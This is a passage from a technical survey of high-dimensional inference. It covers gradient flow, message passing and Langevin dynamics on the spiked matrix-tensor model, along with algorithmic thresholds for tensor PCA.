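When the two spikes have equal strength λ, this requires λ to be at least 1.155. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, the formula gives such a point a correlation of about 0.67 with each spike, close to the 0.71 for the direction halfway between them.

A descent method that stopped at a point strongly correlated with both spikes would return a mixture of them, but the signal alone suggests that it would not stop there. Along the great circle from one spike to the other, the signal contributes −λ(cos³φ + sin³φ), which is highest halfway, at about −0.71λ, and decreases to −λ at either spike. Piccolo's numerical evaluation for two spikes supports this. The exponent for local minima reaches zero next to each spike but not at points strongly correlated with both, so these points are more likely to be saddles.

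This result concerns average counts, and nobody has proved what the typical counts are. The loss also depends on a single vector σ, whereas maximum likelihood for several spikes optimises over a set of perpendicular vectors. Piccolo leaves the count for that harder problem open.

Extra spikes do not remove the spurious minima either, because signals of order three or higher do not affect the minima perpendicular to all the spikes.

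## Equations for gradient flow in a combined matrix and tensor problem

The spiked matrix has no bad minima, while the spiked tensor has exponentially many at every constant signal strength. To find out how many bad minima there can be before descent fails, we need an intermediate model in which the minima vanish at a finite signal strength and we can calculate where descent goes. *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2018) introduces such a model, in which the observer sees both a matrix and a tensor with the same hidden spike.

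### One spike, two observations

In this spiked matrix-tensor model, the observer receives

Y_{ij} = √n·uᵢuⱼ + noise of variance Δ₂,

T_{i₁…i_k} = √(n(k−1)!)·u_{i₁}⋯u_{i_k} + noise of variance Δ_k,

with k ≥ 3 and independent Gaussian noise in every entry. A smaller variance means a stronger signal. Maximum likelihood minimises the sum of a matrix loss and a tensor loss, which up to a constant is

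L(σ) = −Q(m) − h(σ), with Q(x) = x^k/(kΔ_k) + x²/(2Δ₂).

Here m is again the correlation with the spike and h is the combined noise. The function Q also describes the noise, because the covariance of h at two unit vectors with inner product x is Q(x)/n. We can therefore compare signal and noise using the derivatives of Q. The signal's slope depends on Q′(m) and its curvature on Q″(m), while Q′(1) and Q″(1) set the size of the noise's slope and curvature.

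On the equator, Q′(0) = 0 and Q″(0) = 1/Δ₂. The signal there comes only from the matrix, as curvature towards the spike, and the tensor adds only noise.

The running example in this section has k = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, and 1/Δ₂ varies. In the units of the earlier sections, the tensor has λ ≈ 0.41, less than half of the 0.853 at which a tensor becomes informative by itself. The matrix has θ = 1/√Δ₂, so its top eigenvector starts to carry information about the spike at 1/Δ₂ = 1. For this tensor noise, no method can recover the spike below 1/Δ₂ = 1, so a failure above that value is due to the method rather than a lack of information in the data.

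The model suits this question better than the spiked tensor does. Its transitions all happen at constant Δ₂ and Δ_k, where even the best estimate has a sizeable error. Approximate message passing, the leading fast algorithm for the model, is also conjectured to be the best polynomial-time method. Neither is true of the spiked tensor, for which other algorithms beat the basic form of message passing.

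### Three functions that describe the flow

Gradient flow moves a point in n dimensions, but for very large n three averages describe it:

- the self-correlation C(t,t′), which is the inner product of σ(t) and σ(t′);
- the response R(t,t′), which measures how much a small push at time t′ displaces σ at time t;
- the correlation with the spike, m(t).

As n grows, these quantities stop depending on the particular noise, and they satisfy equations in which nothing else appears:

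dm/dt = −μ(t)m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s)Q″(C(t,s))m(s) ds

∂R(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t)R(t,t′) + ∫_{t′}^{t} R(t,s)Q″(C(t,s))R(s,t′) ds

∂C(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t)C(t,t′) + Q′(m(t))m(t′) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s)Q″(C(t,s))C(t′,s) ds + ∫₀^{t′} R(t′,s)Q′(C(t,s)) ds

The function μ(t) keeps σ on the sphere and follows from the condition C(t,t) = 1. In the first equation, Q′(m) is the pull of the signal, and the integral is a memory term. The noise is fixed throughout a run, so σ becomes correlated with it, and a displacement at time s changes the noise gradient at σ's later positions. The response measures how much of that displacement remains at time t.

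Physicists derived equations of this type in the early 1990s for noise without a spike, by writing down the probability of a whole trajectory, averaging it over the noise and letting n go to infinity. Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet made the spike-free case rigorous in 2006. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023) proves the equations for dynamics that stay exactly on the sphere, and its argument also covers noise of several orders at once. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Langevin Dynamics in Spiked Matrix Models* (2022) proves a version for the spiked matrix, where the response function drops out, which makes the system much simpler. For the matrix and tensor together with a spike, the derivation remains a physics argument, though Sarao Mannelli and colleagues consider a proof along the same lines very plausible.

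The equations hold only over times that stay fixed as n goes to infinity, so, as Bonnaire and colleagues stress, they cannot describe times that grow with n. A random start has zero correlation in this limit, and m = 0 at all times is a solution. To study the escape from the equator, one instead starts the equations at a tiny positive correlation. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied this starting value from 10^{−10} to 10^{−42}, which changed the time to reach the spike but not the signal strength at which that time became infinite.

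### Where descent stalls

When the signal is weak, m stays at zero and the equations reduce to those for pure noise, which physicists had already solved for long times. In that solution, descent keeps slowing down but never quite stops, a behavior physicists call aging. The distance it covers in a fixed time shrinks toward zero, and it moves appreciably only over periods comparable to the time since the start.

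The Hessian shows where the flow is heading. At a critical point on the equator it has the form

√Q″(1)·(GOE + t·I − θvvᵀ), with θ = Q″(0)/√Q″(1),

where v is the direction towards the spike. The shift t is −(kL_k + 2L₂)/√Q″(1), where L_k and L₂ are the tensor's and the matrix's shares of the loss. As in the spiked tensor, t rises as the loss falls, and typical critical points become minima at t = 2, where the lower edge of the semicircle touches zero. The critical points there are the threshold minima, which are the most numerous of all local minima, the highest and the flattest.

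Because they are so numerous and so flat, threshold minima are the natural candidates for the largest basins of attraction. In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues took this as a working hypothesis and then checked it. They solved the equations numerically at 1/Δ₂ = 1.9, and t rose from zero and levelled off at 2. The loss approached

L_th = −Q′(1)/√Q″(1) − Q(1)(Q″(1) − Q′(1))/(√Q″(1)·Q′(1)),

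which is about −1.69 at this point. They obtained the same expression from the Kac–Rice count of critical points and from the long-time solution of the dynamical equations.

### The threshold from the Hessian

Under a quadratic signal, minima with almost flat directions become saddles as soon as θ exceeds 1, and the matrix has the same effect on the threshold minima here. The term −θvvᵀ then pulls one eigenvalue out of the semicircle (the BBP transition) and moves it to

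√Q″(1)·(t − θ − 1/θ).

At t = 2 this equals −√Q″(1)·(θ − 1)²/θ, which is negative. Its eigenvector has a non-vanishing correlation with the spike, so the minimum turns into a saddle whose only downward direction points towards u. Gradient flow should therefore start to succeed at θ = 1, that is, at

Q″(0) = √Q″(1).

Since Q″(0) = 1/Δ₂ and Q″(1) = (k−1)/Δ_k + 1/Δ₂, this is a quadratic equation for 1/Δ₂, with the solution

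1/Δ₂ = ½(1 + √(1 + 4(k−1)/Δ_k)).

For k = 3 and Δ₃ = 1 the threshold is exactly 2.

The table uses the four signal strengths that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues chose as illustrations. Its numbers come from the formulas above, and the correlations in the last column come from the condition m²Q′(1) = Q′(m)²(1 − m²), which the informative minimum satisfies.

| 1/Δ₂ | θ | Loss of threshold minima | Lowest curvature there | Where the flow ends |
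|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | −1.57 | 0 | threshold minima, m = 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | −1.69 | 0 | threshold minima, m = 0 |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | −1.81 | −0.022 | informative minimum, m ≈ 0.81 |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −1.92 | −0.105 | informative minimum, m ≈ 0.84 |

In the last two cases, the loss first levels off near its threshold value, as though descent had got stuck, and later drops to its value at the informative minimum. The plateau is shorter when the curvature is more negative.

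### The threshold from the dynamics

The second derivation determines whether a tiny correlation δ with the spike grows or dies out while the rest of the system ages. It does not use the Hessian or the counts.

The long-time solution splits the response into a fast part, which depends only on t − t′ and fades within a finite time, and a slow part. The slow part is so thinly spread that its effect over any fixed stretch of time is negligible. Suppose m(t) = δe^{Λt} with a small growth rate Λ. The three terms of the equation for m then become simple:

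1. The constraint term tends to −μ∞m, where μ∞ is the long-time value of μ.
2. The signal's pull Q′(m) is approximately Q″(0)m, because m is tiny.
3. In the memory integral, m hardly changes while the fast response fades, and C is still 1. The integral is therefore Q″(1)R̄m, where R̄ is the total fast response. The slow part drops out.

This gives

dm/dt = [−μ∞ + Q″(0) + Q″(1)R̄]·m.

The long-time solution also gives the constants μ∞ = 2√Q″(1) and R̄ = 1/√Q″(1). The Hessian's semicircle has radius 2√Q″(1) and is centred at μ∞, so its lower edge is at zero. R̄ is the average of one over the curvature, taken over that semicircle. With these values, the bracket becomes Q″(0) − √Q″(1), which changes sign at the same threshold as before.

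The two derivations agree on the growth rate as well as the threshold. Keeping Λ inside the response integral instead of setting it to zero gives a growth rate of √Q″(1)·(θ + 1/θ − 2), which equals the magnitude of the negative curvature in the first derivation. The correlation therefore takes about 45 units of time to grow by a factor of e at 1/Δ₂ = 2.3, and about 10 at 2.7. Just above the threshold, the rate is proportional to the square of the distance from it, as in the search phase for the spiked matrix.

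### Bad minima that descent never meets

Gradient flow succeeds at 1/Δ₂ = 2 even though the landscape still has exponentially many uninformative minima. To leading order, the logarithm of their average number on the equator is about 0.001n, which gives roughly 10²⁸ minima for n = 65,535. At 1/Δ₂ = 2.3, the logarithm is still about 0.0006n.

As with a quadratic signal, the deeper minima stay stable longer because their flattest directions have more curvature, so the threshold minima at the top lose their stability first. Descent from a random start comes from above and reaches these first. They are now saddles, so it leaves along their one downward direction, towards the spike, and never gets down to the level of the remaining bad minima. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this surfing on saddles, and they argue that for large n a random start almost surely lies outside the basins of the lower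 minima. In a problem with few dimensions, a random start has a definite chance of landing in any basin.

As 1/Δ₂ increases further, the negative direction appears at lower and lower minima until no spurious minima are left. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues place this landscape trivialization at 1/Δ₂ = 2.57, based on the average number of minima in the whole band around the equator.

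For odd k, the value at which the bad minima disappear depends on m. In the example, the signal's curvature is Q″(m) = 2m + 1/Δ₂, which is weaker at negative m, so minima on the side facing away from the spike disappear last. Evaluating their formula numerically shows that the minima at m = 0 vanish at about 2.46 and the last ones, near m = −0.07, at 2.57. Their replica calculation indicates that average and typical counts agree on the equator here too, so in a typical data set the bad minima disappear between 2.46 and 2.57, well above the 2.0 at which gradient flow starts to work.

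### Numerical checks

Before anyone had a formula for the threshold, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimated it in *Passed & Spurious* by solving the dynamical equations numerically. They recorded how long the flow took to reach half of its final correlation, fitted a power law to these times, and took the signal strength at which it diverges as the threshold. For Δ₃ = 1 the fit gave 1.97, close to the exact 2. For Δ₃ = 4 it gave 1.35, compared with 1.37 from the formula. Extrapolating a divergence is weaker evidence than observing one, which would take infinite time, but two independent derivations support the fitted values.

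The equations assume infinite n, so *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* also reports simulations of gradient descent with n = 65,535, over 100 random problems, at the four signal strengths in the table. The simulated loss curves agreed very well with the solution of the equations.

A full tensor of this size has about 5 × 10¹³ distinct entries, too many to process at every step. The simulations kept about n² of them, some 4 × 10⁹, along with n^{3/2} entries of the matrix, and adjusted the rest of the set-up so that the loss kept the same mean and variance to leading order. With far fewer entries, descent would align with a few large ones and the results would be meaningless. The simulations therefore confirm that the equations describe large finite systems, though the systems were thinned out. They also place the threshold between the two test points, 1.9 and 2.3, which is much less precise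 than the formula.

### Slow descent without bad minima

Gradient flow can be slow even when the landscape has no bad minima. At Δ₃ = 4, bad minima exist only when 1/Δ₂ is below 1.57. The time that gradient flow needs already rises steeply as 1/Δ₂ decreases toward this value. It continues to rise smoothly through 1.57 and diverges only near 1.35.

This is because the growth rate from the second derivation is about 0.011 at 1/Δ₂ = 1.57, so the correlation takes about 90 units of time to grow by a factor of e. Descent spends this time near saddles that were minima at a weaker signal and now slope only gently towards the spike. The absence of bad minima is therefore neither necessary for descent to succeed nor sufficient for it to be fast.

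### Message passing on the same loss

Gradient flow is not the best way to minimise this loss. Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm that resembles repeated multiplication of a vector by a matrix, with one important correction. Its maximum-likelihood version does the following at each step:

1. It multiplies the current estimate into the data, which gives Yx/Δ₂ plus the tensor summed against x over all but one index and divided by Δ_k, up to scale factors.
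2. It subtracts a multiple of the previous estimate, known as the Onsager reaction term.
3. It rescales the result to the sphere.

The subtraction removes the feedback that arises because the same noise acts at every step. After it, the noise behaves as if it were fresh each time, and for large n a single number tracks the algorithm:

m_{new} = Q′(m)/√(Q′(1) + Q′(m)²).

The signal contributes Q′(m) along the spike, and the noise contributes a random vector of squared length Q′(1). When m is small, each step multiplies it by Q″(0)/√Q′(1). The correlation therefore grows if

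Q″(0) > √Q′(1).

Gradient flow has the same condition with Q″(1) in place of Q′(1). For k ≥ 3, Q″(1) is larger than Q′(1), so message passing succeeds at a weaker signal than gradient flow. In the example, the condition for message passing is 1/Δ₂ > 1.62, and the correlation jumps from zero to about 0.72 at that threshold.

This algorithm converges only to stationary points of the loss, and it reaches the same correlation as gradient flow wherever both succeed. Between 1.62 and 2.0, it finds the informative minimum, while gradient flow gets stuck on the same loss. Local minima do not stop the algorithm because it does not follow the gradient.

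The Bayes-optimal version of message passing estimates the average of the posterior distribution instead of its peak. It needs only 1/Δ₂ > 1, whatever the tensor noise. Minimising the loss is therefore itself a disadvantage, but the errors of the two versions quickly become almost equal as 1/Δ₂ grows.

Gradient flow on the matrix alone recovers the spike for every 1/Δ₂ above 1. At 1/Δ₂ = 1.9 it reaches a correlation of about 0.69 with the spike, while gradient flow on both observations reaches zero. The tensor does contain information about the spike, and the informative minimum of the combined loss is a better estimate than the one from the matrix alone. But on the equator, where the flow begins, the tensor contributes only noise, and this noise creates the minima that stop the flow.

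### Adding noise to the descent

*Marvels and Pitfalls* studied Langevin dynamics on this model before anyone analysed gradient flow there. The dynamics include random noise, whose strength is called the temperature. At a particular temperature, the long-run distribution of σ is exactly the posterior, so a long enough run gives the Bayes-optimal estimate, though it may take an unreasonably long time.

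The dynamical equations need only small changes to include the random noise of Langevin dynamics. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved them for Δ₃ = 1 from a starting correlation of 10^{−40}. The time to find the spike diverged at Δ₂ ≈ 0.72, or 1/Δ₂ ≈ 1.39. Bayes-optimal message passing, which is fast, works once 1/Δ₂ exceeds 1, so Langevin dynamics fails for 1/Δ₂ between 1 and about 1.39 even though a fast algorithm gets the optimal answer there.

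To explain the threshold, they assumed that the dynamics first settles near the threshold states, the counterparts of threshold minima at non-zero temperature. In such a state σ keeps moving, and two snapshots taken far apart in time have an overlap q below 1. This overlap satisfies 1/(1 − q) = √Q″(q), and the state becomes unstable towards the spike when

Q″(0) = √Q″(q).

Without random noise, q = 1 and the condition becomes the one for gradient flow. For k = 3 it gives 1/Δ₂ = max(√(2/Δ₃), 1). At Δ₃ = 1 this is 1.41, close to the numerical value of 1.39. Random noise helps because σ fluctuates within a threshold state, which smooths out part of the tensor's roughness and reduces Q″(1) to Q″(q).

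The next table gives the value of 1/Δ₂ above which each method works, for k = 3 and two levels of tensor noise. The values come from the formulas, except in the last row.

| Method or event | Condition | Δ₃ = 1 | Δ₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal message passing | Q″(0) = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Langevin dynamics on the posterior | Q″(0) = √Q″(q) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Maximum-likelihood message passing | Q″(0) = √Q′(1) | 1.62 | 1.21 |
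| Gradient flow | Q″(0) = √Q″(1) | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Last uninformative minima vanish | average count | 2.57 | 1.57 |

Apart from Bayes-optimal message passing, every method needs a less noisy matrix when the tensor is less noisy. This is surprising, because a less noisy tensor carries more information. With Δ₂ fixed at 0.7, Langevin dynamics took much longer to find the spike as Δ₃ decreased, although it reached a higher final correlation. Message passing on the same problems became more accurate and stayed fast. A smaller Δ₃ gives more weight to the tensor term in the loss, which is the term that makes the landscape rough.

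This suggests starting with the matrix alone and slowly turning on the tensor once σ is correlated with the spike. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that this gets Langevin dynamics past the region where it otherwise fails. They note that this is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because the procedure deliberately uses the wrong noise level for the tensor even though the right one is known. By contrast, wrong parameters provably never help Bayes-optimal message passing.

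*Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for a non-symmetric version of the model. Estimating the matrix part first and using the result to infer the tensor part attains the Bayes-optimal thresholds with two simple spectral methods, although the final estimate is less accurate. Minimising the combined loss directly does worse when the tensor dominates. Both remedies require knowing which part of the loss is easy, and in most problems the loss does not separate cleanly into easy and hard parts.

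### What remains unproved

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjectured the gradient-flow threshold in 2019, and no proof seems to have appeared since. The 2024 review *Statistical physics of complex systems* still calls the mechanism a proposal.

The missing step is the long-time behaviour of the flow. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* proves that low-temperature dynamics approaches the threshold loss, but only for noise of a single order, where all flat minima lie at the same loss. With noise of two orders, as here, flat minima exist over a range of losses, and descent need not end at the loss given by the classical solution. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) solved the equations for many mixtures without a spike. Descent reached the threshold loss, within numerical precision, when the two orders were close, but ended clearly above it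 when they were far apart. A possible reason, given in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2024), is that in mixtures the set of points at a given loss breaks into separate pieces before descent reaches the threshold. When descent starts from a partly optimised point, the final loss also depends on that point, and *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* lists the relation between the starting point and the final loss as an open problem.

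These findings weaken the claim about which minima trap the flow more than the threshold formula. On the equator, θ = Q″(0)/√Q″(1) is the same at every critical point, whatever its loss. If the flow ends at minima whose flattest directions have zero curvature, these minima all become unstable at θ = 1, whether they lie at the threshold loss or above it. The second derivation also depends mainly on this flatness, through the values of μ∞ and R̄, but it assumes in addition that the slow part of the response is negligible.

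The same feature limits how far the result generalizes. According to the review, the argument requires that all the minima that attract descent become unstable at the same signal strength, and that nothing except the spike attract it after that. The review calls this model the "(pathological) exception" because it satisfies both conditions, and gives phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their signs, as a more realistic case that violates them. It also questions whether a general theory of the gradient-flow threshold is possible, since the final state of descent on a rough landscape can depend on arbitrary details of its first steps.

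## Convergence proofs for descent and sampling from a random start

For the spiked tensor without an additional matrix, the dynamical equations predict that descent stays on the equator at every constant λ. But at finite n, a random start has a small correlation with the spike, which descent can amplify if the signal grows with n. In *Algorithmic Thresholds for Tensor PCA*, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that a signal growing slightly faster than n^{(k−2)/2} is enough. Other polynomial-time algorithms need only n^{(k−2)/4}. Until 2026 it was unclear whether a method that moves through the landscape step by step from a random start could match that threshold.

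### The entropic pull

Take Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature β, scaled so that in the long run it visits each σ with probability proportional to e^{−βnL(σ)}. Without noise in the data, the correlation follows

dm/dt = βkλm^{k−1}(1 − m²) − m,

apart from random fluctuations of order n^{−1/2}. The first term comes from the slope of the signal. The second is an entropic pull towards the equator. Each random step moves σ in a direction that is almost perpendicular to u, and rescaling σ to unit length then shrinks all the components it had before, including the one along u. Random steps therefore carry σ back to where almost all of the sphere's area lies.

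Near the equator, the ratio of the signal's pull to the entropic pull is βkλm^{k−2}. If the starting correlation m₀ makes this ratio larger than 1, the correlation grows, which raises the ratio further. Otherwise it decays. Escape therefore requires λm₀^{k−2} to be of order one, and with m₀ of order n^{−1/2} this means

λ of order n^{(k−2)/2}.

For k = 3, β = 1, n = 10,000 and m₀ = 0.01, the ratio is 3 at λ = 100, and the correlation rises sharply after about 0.4 units of time. At λ = 30 the ratio is 0.9 and the correlation decays. For the spiked matrix, the ratio does not depend on m, so a constant λ is enough.

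Gradient flow takes no random steps, so it has no entropic pull. Near the equator, the signal must instead overcome the slope of the noise. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, the signal and noise slopes are equal at a typical start when λ ≈ 41. The threshold for λ scales as n^{(k−2)/2} whether the signal is opposed by the entropic pull or by the noise. The landscape gives the same scaling, since the uninformative minima lie in a band around the equator whose width shrinks like λ^{−1/(k−2)}, and a random start falls outside that band when λ is of order n^{(k−2)/2}.

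### Success above the scale

The theorem covers gradient flow and Langevin dynamics at any fixed temperature. Suppose λ = n^α with α > (k−2)/2, and the start is drawn uniformly from the half of the sphere with positive correlation. Then for every ε > 0 there is a time that does not grow with n, after which the correlation stays above 1 − ε over any fixed period, with probability tending to one. The restriction to half the sphere is minor. For even k, a start with negative correlation leads to −u, which recovers the signal equally well. For odd k, the signal pushes such a start back to the equator, where the push fades, but one can run the method from both σ and −σ, one of which has positive correlation.

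The hard part of the proof is controlling the noise. Its slope towards the spike is of order n^{−1/2} at a typical point but of order one at some points, and the path of descent could lead to such points because it depends on the noise. Ben Arous and colleagues compare this path with the one that noise alone would produce. Neither the noise nor a uniform random start favours any direction, so the noise-only path is very unlikely to drift strongly towards or away from u in a fixed time, during which the signal amplifies the correlation with u.

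The guarantee is much weaker without such information about the start. If we know only that the start's correlation with the spike is of order n^{−1/2}, and assume the worst possible noise around it, the proof needs λ above n^{(k−1)/2}. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, that threshold is 10,000 instead of 100.

Above the scale, descent on a spiked tensor provably succeeds from a random start, even though the landscape still has exponentially many bad minima. For k = 3, n = 10,000 and λ = 100, there are about 10^{57} of them. They lie in a band near the equator that ends, on the side facing the spike, at a correlation of about 0.0043. About a third of the starts with positive correlation lie inside this band. When λ grows faster than √n, this share tends to zero, and a typical start then has no bad minima between it and the spike.

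### Failure below the scale

For λ below n^{(k−2)/2}, Ben Arous and colleagues proved failure only for starts drawn from the long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics on the noise alone, restricted to positive correlation with the signal. If λ = n^α with α < (k−2)/2, the dynamics from such a start needs time at least e^{cn^ε} to raise the correlation to 2n^{−1/2+ε}, for some constant c and every small ε > 0, except with very small probability.

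The proof uses a free energy well, meaning a region that the dynamics can leave only through states of much lower probability. A rough calculation shows where it comes from. In the long run, the probability of a small correlation m is proportional to

e^{−n(m²/2 − βλm^k)}.

The first term in the exponent comes from the shrinking area of the sphere as m grows, and the second comes from the signal. As m increases, the probability falls until βkλm^{k−2} = 1, where the two pulls balance, and then rises. For k = 3, the logarithm of the probability at its lowest point is n/(54β²λ²) below its value at the equator, and the time to escape grows roughly exponentially in this barrier.

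With n = 10,000 and β = 1, the barrier is 185 at λ = 1, 21 at λ = 3 and 1.9 at λ = 10. At λ = n^{1/4} it equals √n/54, so it reaches 185 only at n = 10⁸. In a simulation of moderate size, Langevin dynamics may therefore recover the spike when λ is well below √n, even if it fails at such λ for large n.

Ben Arous and colleagues conjectured that a uniform start also fails below the scale, since their special starts become nearly uniform at high temperature. Bandeira, Maillard, Nickl and Wang later conjectured the same. Das and Schramm still described the conjecture as open in October 2026, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared. Das and Schramm regard the special starts as closer to the worst case than to a typical random start, because those starts depend on the noise. The failure cannot extend to every start near the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that for large constant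 λ there are "equatorial passes", starting points with correlation of order n^{−1/2} from which Langevin dynamics reaches a constant correlation. They exist because the slope of the noise is of order one at some points and can push σ off the equator by itself.

Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the weak signal on the equator, not to the number of minima. One way to test this is to remove the noise from the data. The loss is then −λm^k, which has no bad minima, yet Langevin dynamics below the scale still takes exponential time because of the entropic pull, so it can fail without bad minima. By contrast, the correlation under gradient flow never decreases without noise, and the flow escapes after a time of about n^{(k−2)/2}/(k(k−2)λ), which is 33 for k = 3, n = 10,000 and λ = 1. If gradient flow fails below the scale, the noise must therefore be responsible, through its slopes,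 its minima or both.

Their other evidence comes from signals of lower order. If the signal is m^j with j < 2, a large constant λ is enough for recovery, whatever the order of the noise. But for a linear signal, the last bad minima also vanish at a constant λ, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

### Unfolding and the algorithmic threshold

Algorithms that do not descend the loss get by with much weaker signals. Montanari and Richard analysed tensor unfolding, which rearranges the entries of the tensor into a matrix and then applies ordinary PCA. For k = 3 the matrix has n rows, and its n² columns correspond to pairs of indices. Call it M and consider the n × n matrix MMᵀ, ignoring constants:

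1. The signal contributes λ²uuᵀ.
2. Each diagonal entry of the noise part is a sum of n² squares of size 1/n, which is about n. All diagonal entries are nearly equal, so they shift all the eigenvalues by the same amount and leave the eigenvectors alone.
3. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of n² products of size 1/n with random signs, so it is of order one. A random matrix with such entries has eigenvalues up to order √n.

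The top eigenvector therefore aligns with the spike once λ² exceeds √n, that is, once λ exceeds n^{1/4}. This is another BBP transition, in a matrix built from the tensor.

Montanari and Richard's proof compares λ with the largest singular value of the unfolded noise. For k = 3 that value is of order √n, so they could prove success only above n^{1/2}. They conjectured that the threshold is n^{(k−2)/4} for every k, and their simulations agreed for k = 3. For even k and noise without symmetry between the indices, they proved a sharp version of the conjecture by adding a second unfolding. The top singular vector of the unfolded tensor estimates u^{⊗k/2}. Rearranging that vector into a matrix spreads its noise over so many directions that another PCA recovers u almost exactly, even if the first estimate was poor.

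Das and Schramm report that in 2015 Hopkins, Shi and Steurer reached the same threshold for odd k with a variant of unfolding derived from the sum-of-squares method. This method bounds the maximum of a polynomial by using convex optimisation to search for a proof that the bound minus the polynomial is a sum of squares. A higher degree D allows more complicated proofs, but the search takes time n^{O(D)}. Later work showed that, up to logarithmic factors, degree D succeeds once λ exceeds (n/D)^{(k−2)/4}. For k = 3, halving the necessary λ therefore requires a degree 16 times as high, which multiplies the exponent in the running time by about 16. The problem thus goes from easy to impossible gradually, but below n^{(k−2)/4} the running time of these algorithms grows faster than any fixed power of n.

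Montanari and Richard also studied tensor power iteration, which repeatedly replaces σ with the vector Y(σ, …, σ, ·), rescaled to length one. One step turns a small correlation m into roughly λm^{k−1}, so the correlation grows only if λm^{k−2} is of order one, which is also the escape condition for Langevin dynamics. They predicted that power iteration from a random start needs λ of order n^{(k−2)/2}, and two later groups proved that this is enough. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, the scale of λ is 100 for power iteration and descent, and 10 for unfolding and sum-of-squares.

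### Lower bounds

Nobody has proved that every polynomial-time algorithm fails below n^{(k−2)/4}. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if they were equal, one could approximate the maximum likelihood estimate in polynomial time. The evidence consists of proofs against particular classes of algorithm, which Das and Schramm review:

- Sum-of-squares fails if λ is below n^{(k−2)/4−ε}, even at a degree that grows like a small power of n.
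- Polynomials of degree D in the entries of Y cannot distinguish a spiked tensor from pure noise when λ is far below (n/D)^{(k−2)/4}. This matches what sum-of-squares achieves. For odd k, the result extends from detecting the spike to weak recovery.
- Statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages over many samples, fail below the threshold in a version of the problem with several observations.

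Reductions from other problems give a different kind of evidence that tensor PCA is hard below the threshold. Brennan and Bresler showed in 2020 that it is hard there if a hypergraph version of the planted clique problem is hard. Planted clique is the problem of finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network. In 2026 Bresler and Harbuzova gave reductions from planted k-XOR, the problem of recovering hidden bits from noisy parities of k of them at a time.

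These results cover most of the techniques that have worked for similar problems and are consistent with every algorithm in this section, but they do not rule out a new kind of algorithm. They also do not explain why descent from a random start should need a signal stronger by a further factor of n^{(k−2)/4}, because that gap is between two kinds of polynomial-time algorithm.

### Averaging the gradient

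One way to close the gap is to start descent from a better point, such as the partial trace of Y. For k = 3, this is the vector whose i-th entry is Σⱼ Y_{ijj}. The signal contributes λu to it, because u is a unit vector, and the noise contributes a random vector of length about √(n/6). When λ is well below √n, the partial trace therefore has a correlation of about 2.4λ/√n with the spike, compared with 1/√n for a random start.

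The table compares both starts with the edge of the band of bad minima for n = 10,000.

| λ | Random start | Partial trace | Edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.009 |

The partial trace leaves the band when λ is about 4, and a typical random start leaves it when λ is about 43. For general n, the partial trace leaves the band when λ is about 0.42n^{1/4}, which matches the algorithmic threshold up to a constant factor.

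In 2017, Anandkumar, Deng, Ge and Mobahi arrived at this starting point by a homotopy method, which smooths the loss until only its broad trend remains, minimizes the smoothed loss and then removes the smoothing. They then ran power iteration on the original tensor from that point.

Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, reached a similar method from the landscape side. At nearly perpendicular points on the sphere, the noise is almost independent, so averaging the gradient over many such points cancels most of it. For odd k, the signal's gradient kλm^{k−1}u points towards u wherever m is not zero, so it survives the averaging. Averaged gradient descent works as follows:

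1. Place a centre point at the middle of the sphere and scatter R copies of σ at random on the sphere around it.
2. Compute the gradient at every copy, average the gradients and move the centre along the average.
3. Scatter new copies around the new centre. As the centre moves outwards, the copies have to lie closer together.
4. When the centre reaches the sphere, all copies coincide, and the method continues as ordinary gradient descent.

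With R copies, they estimate that λ must be of order n^{(k−2)/2}·R^{−(k−2)/(2(k−1))}. For k = 3 this is √n/R^{1/4}, so 16 times as many copies halve the necessary signal. Adding copies stops helping once R is of order n^{(k−1)/2}, when the necessary λ is of order n^{(k−2)/4}. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, this limit is about 10,000 copies.

For even k, the average gradient is zero at the start, because σ and −σ have the same loss and opposite gradients. Biroli and colleagues therefore average the Hessian instead and follow the eigenvector of its lowest eigenvalue. The averaged Hessian is a random matrix plus a rank-one term in the direction of the spike, and it has a BBP transition at λ of order n^{(k−2)/4}. The Hessian at a single random point has the same transition only at order n^{(k−2)/2}, so averaging makes the spike detectable from the curvature at a weaker signal.

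Biroli and colleagues tested the method for k = 3 with n from 30 to 2,000, averaging the gradient over the whole sphere. Recovery began at λ ≈ 0.37n^{1/4}. Over this range n^{1/4} rises only from 2.3 to 6.7, so the simulations support the exponent but do not determine it precisely. The method succeeded when it reached the sphere with λm above about 0.33, somewhat below 0.43, the value above which the average count has no bad minima. The difference did not surprise them, since average counts can exceed typical ones and descent can succeed even when bad minima exist. Their threshold argument is not rigorous, because it assumes that descent recovers the spike whenever it starts outside the band.

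### Local search for sparse spikes

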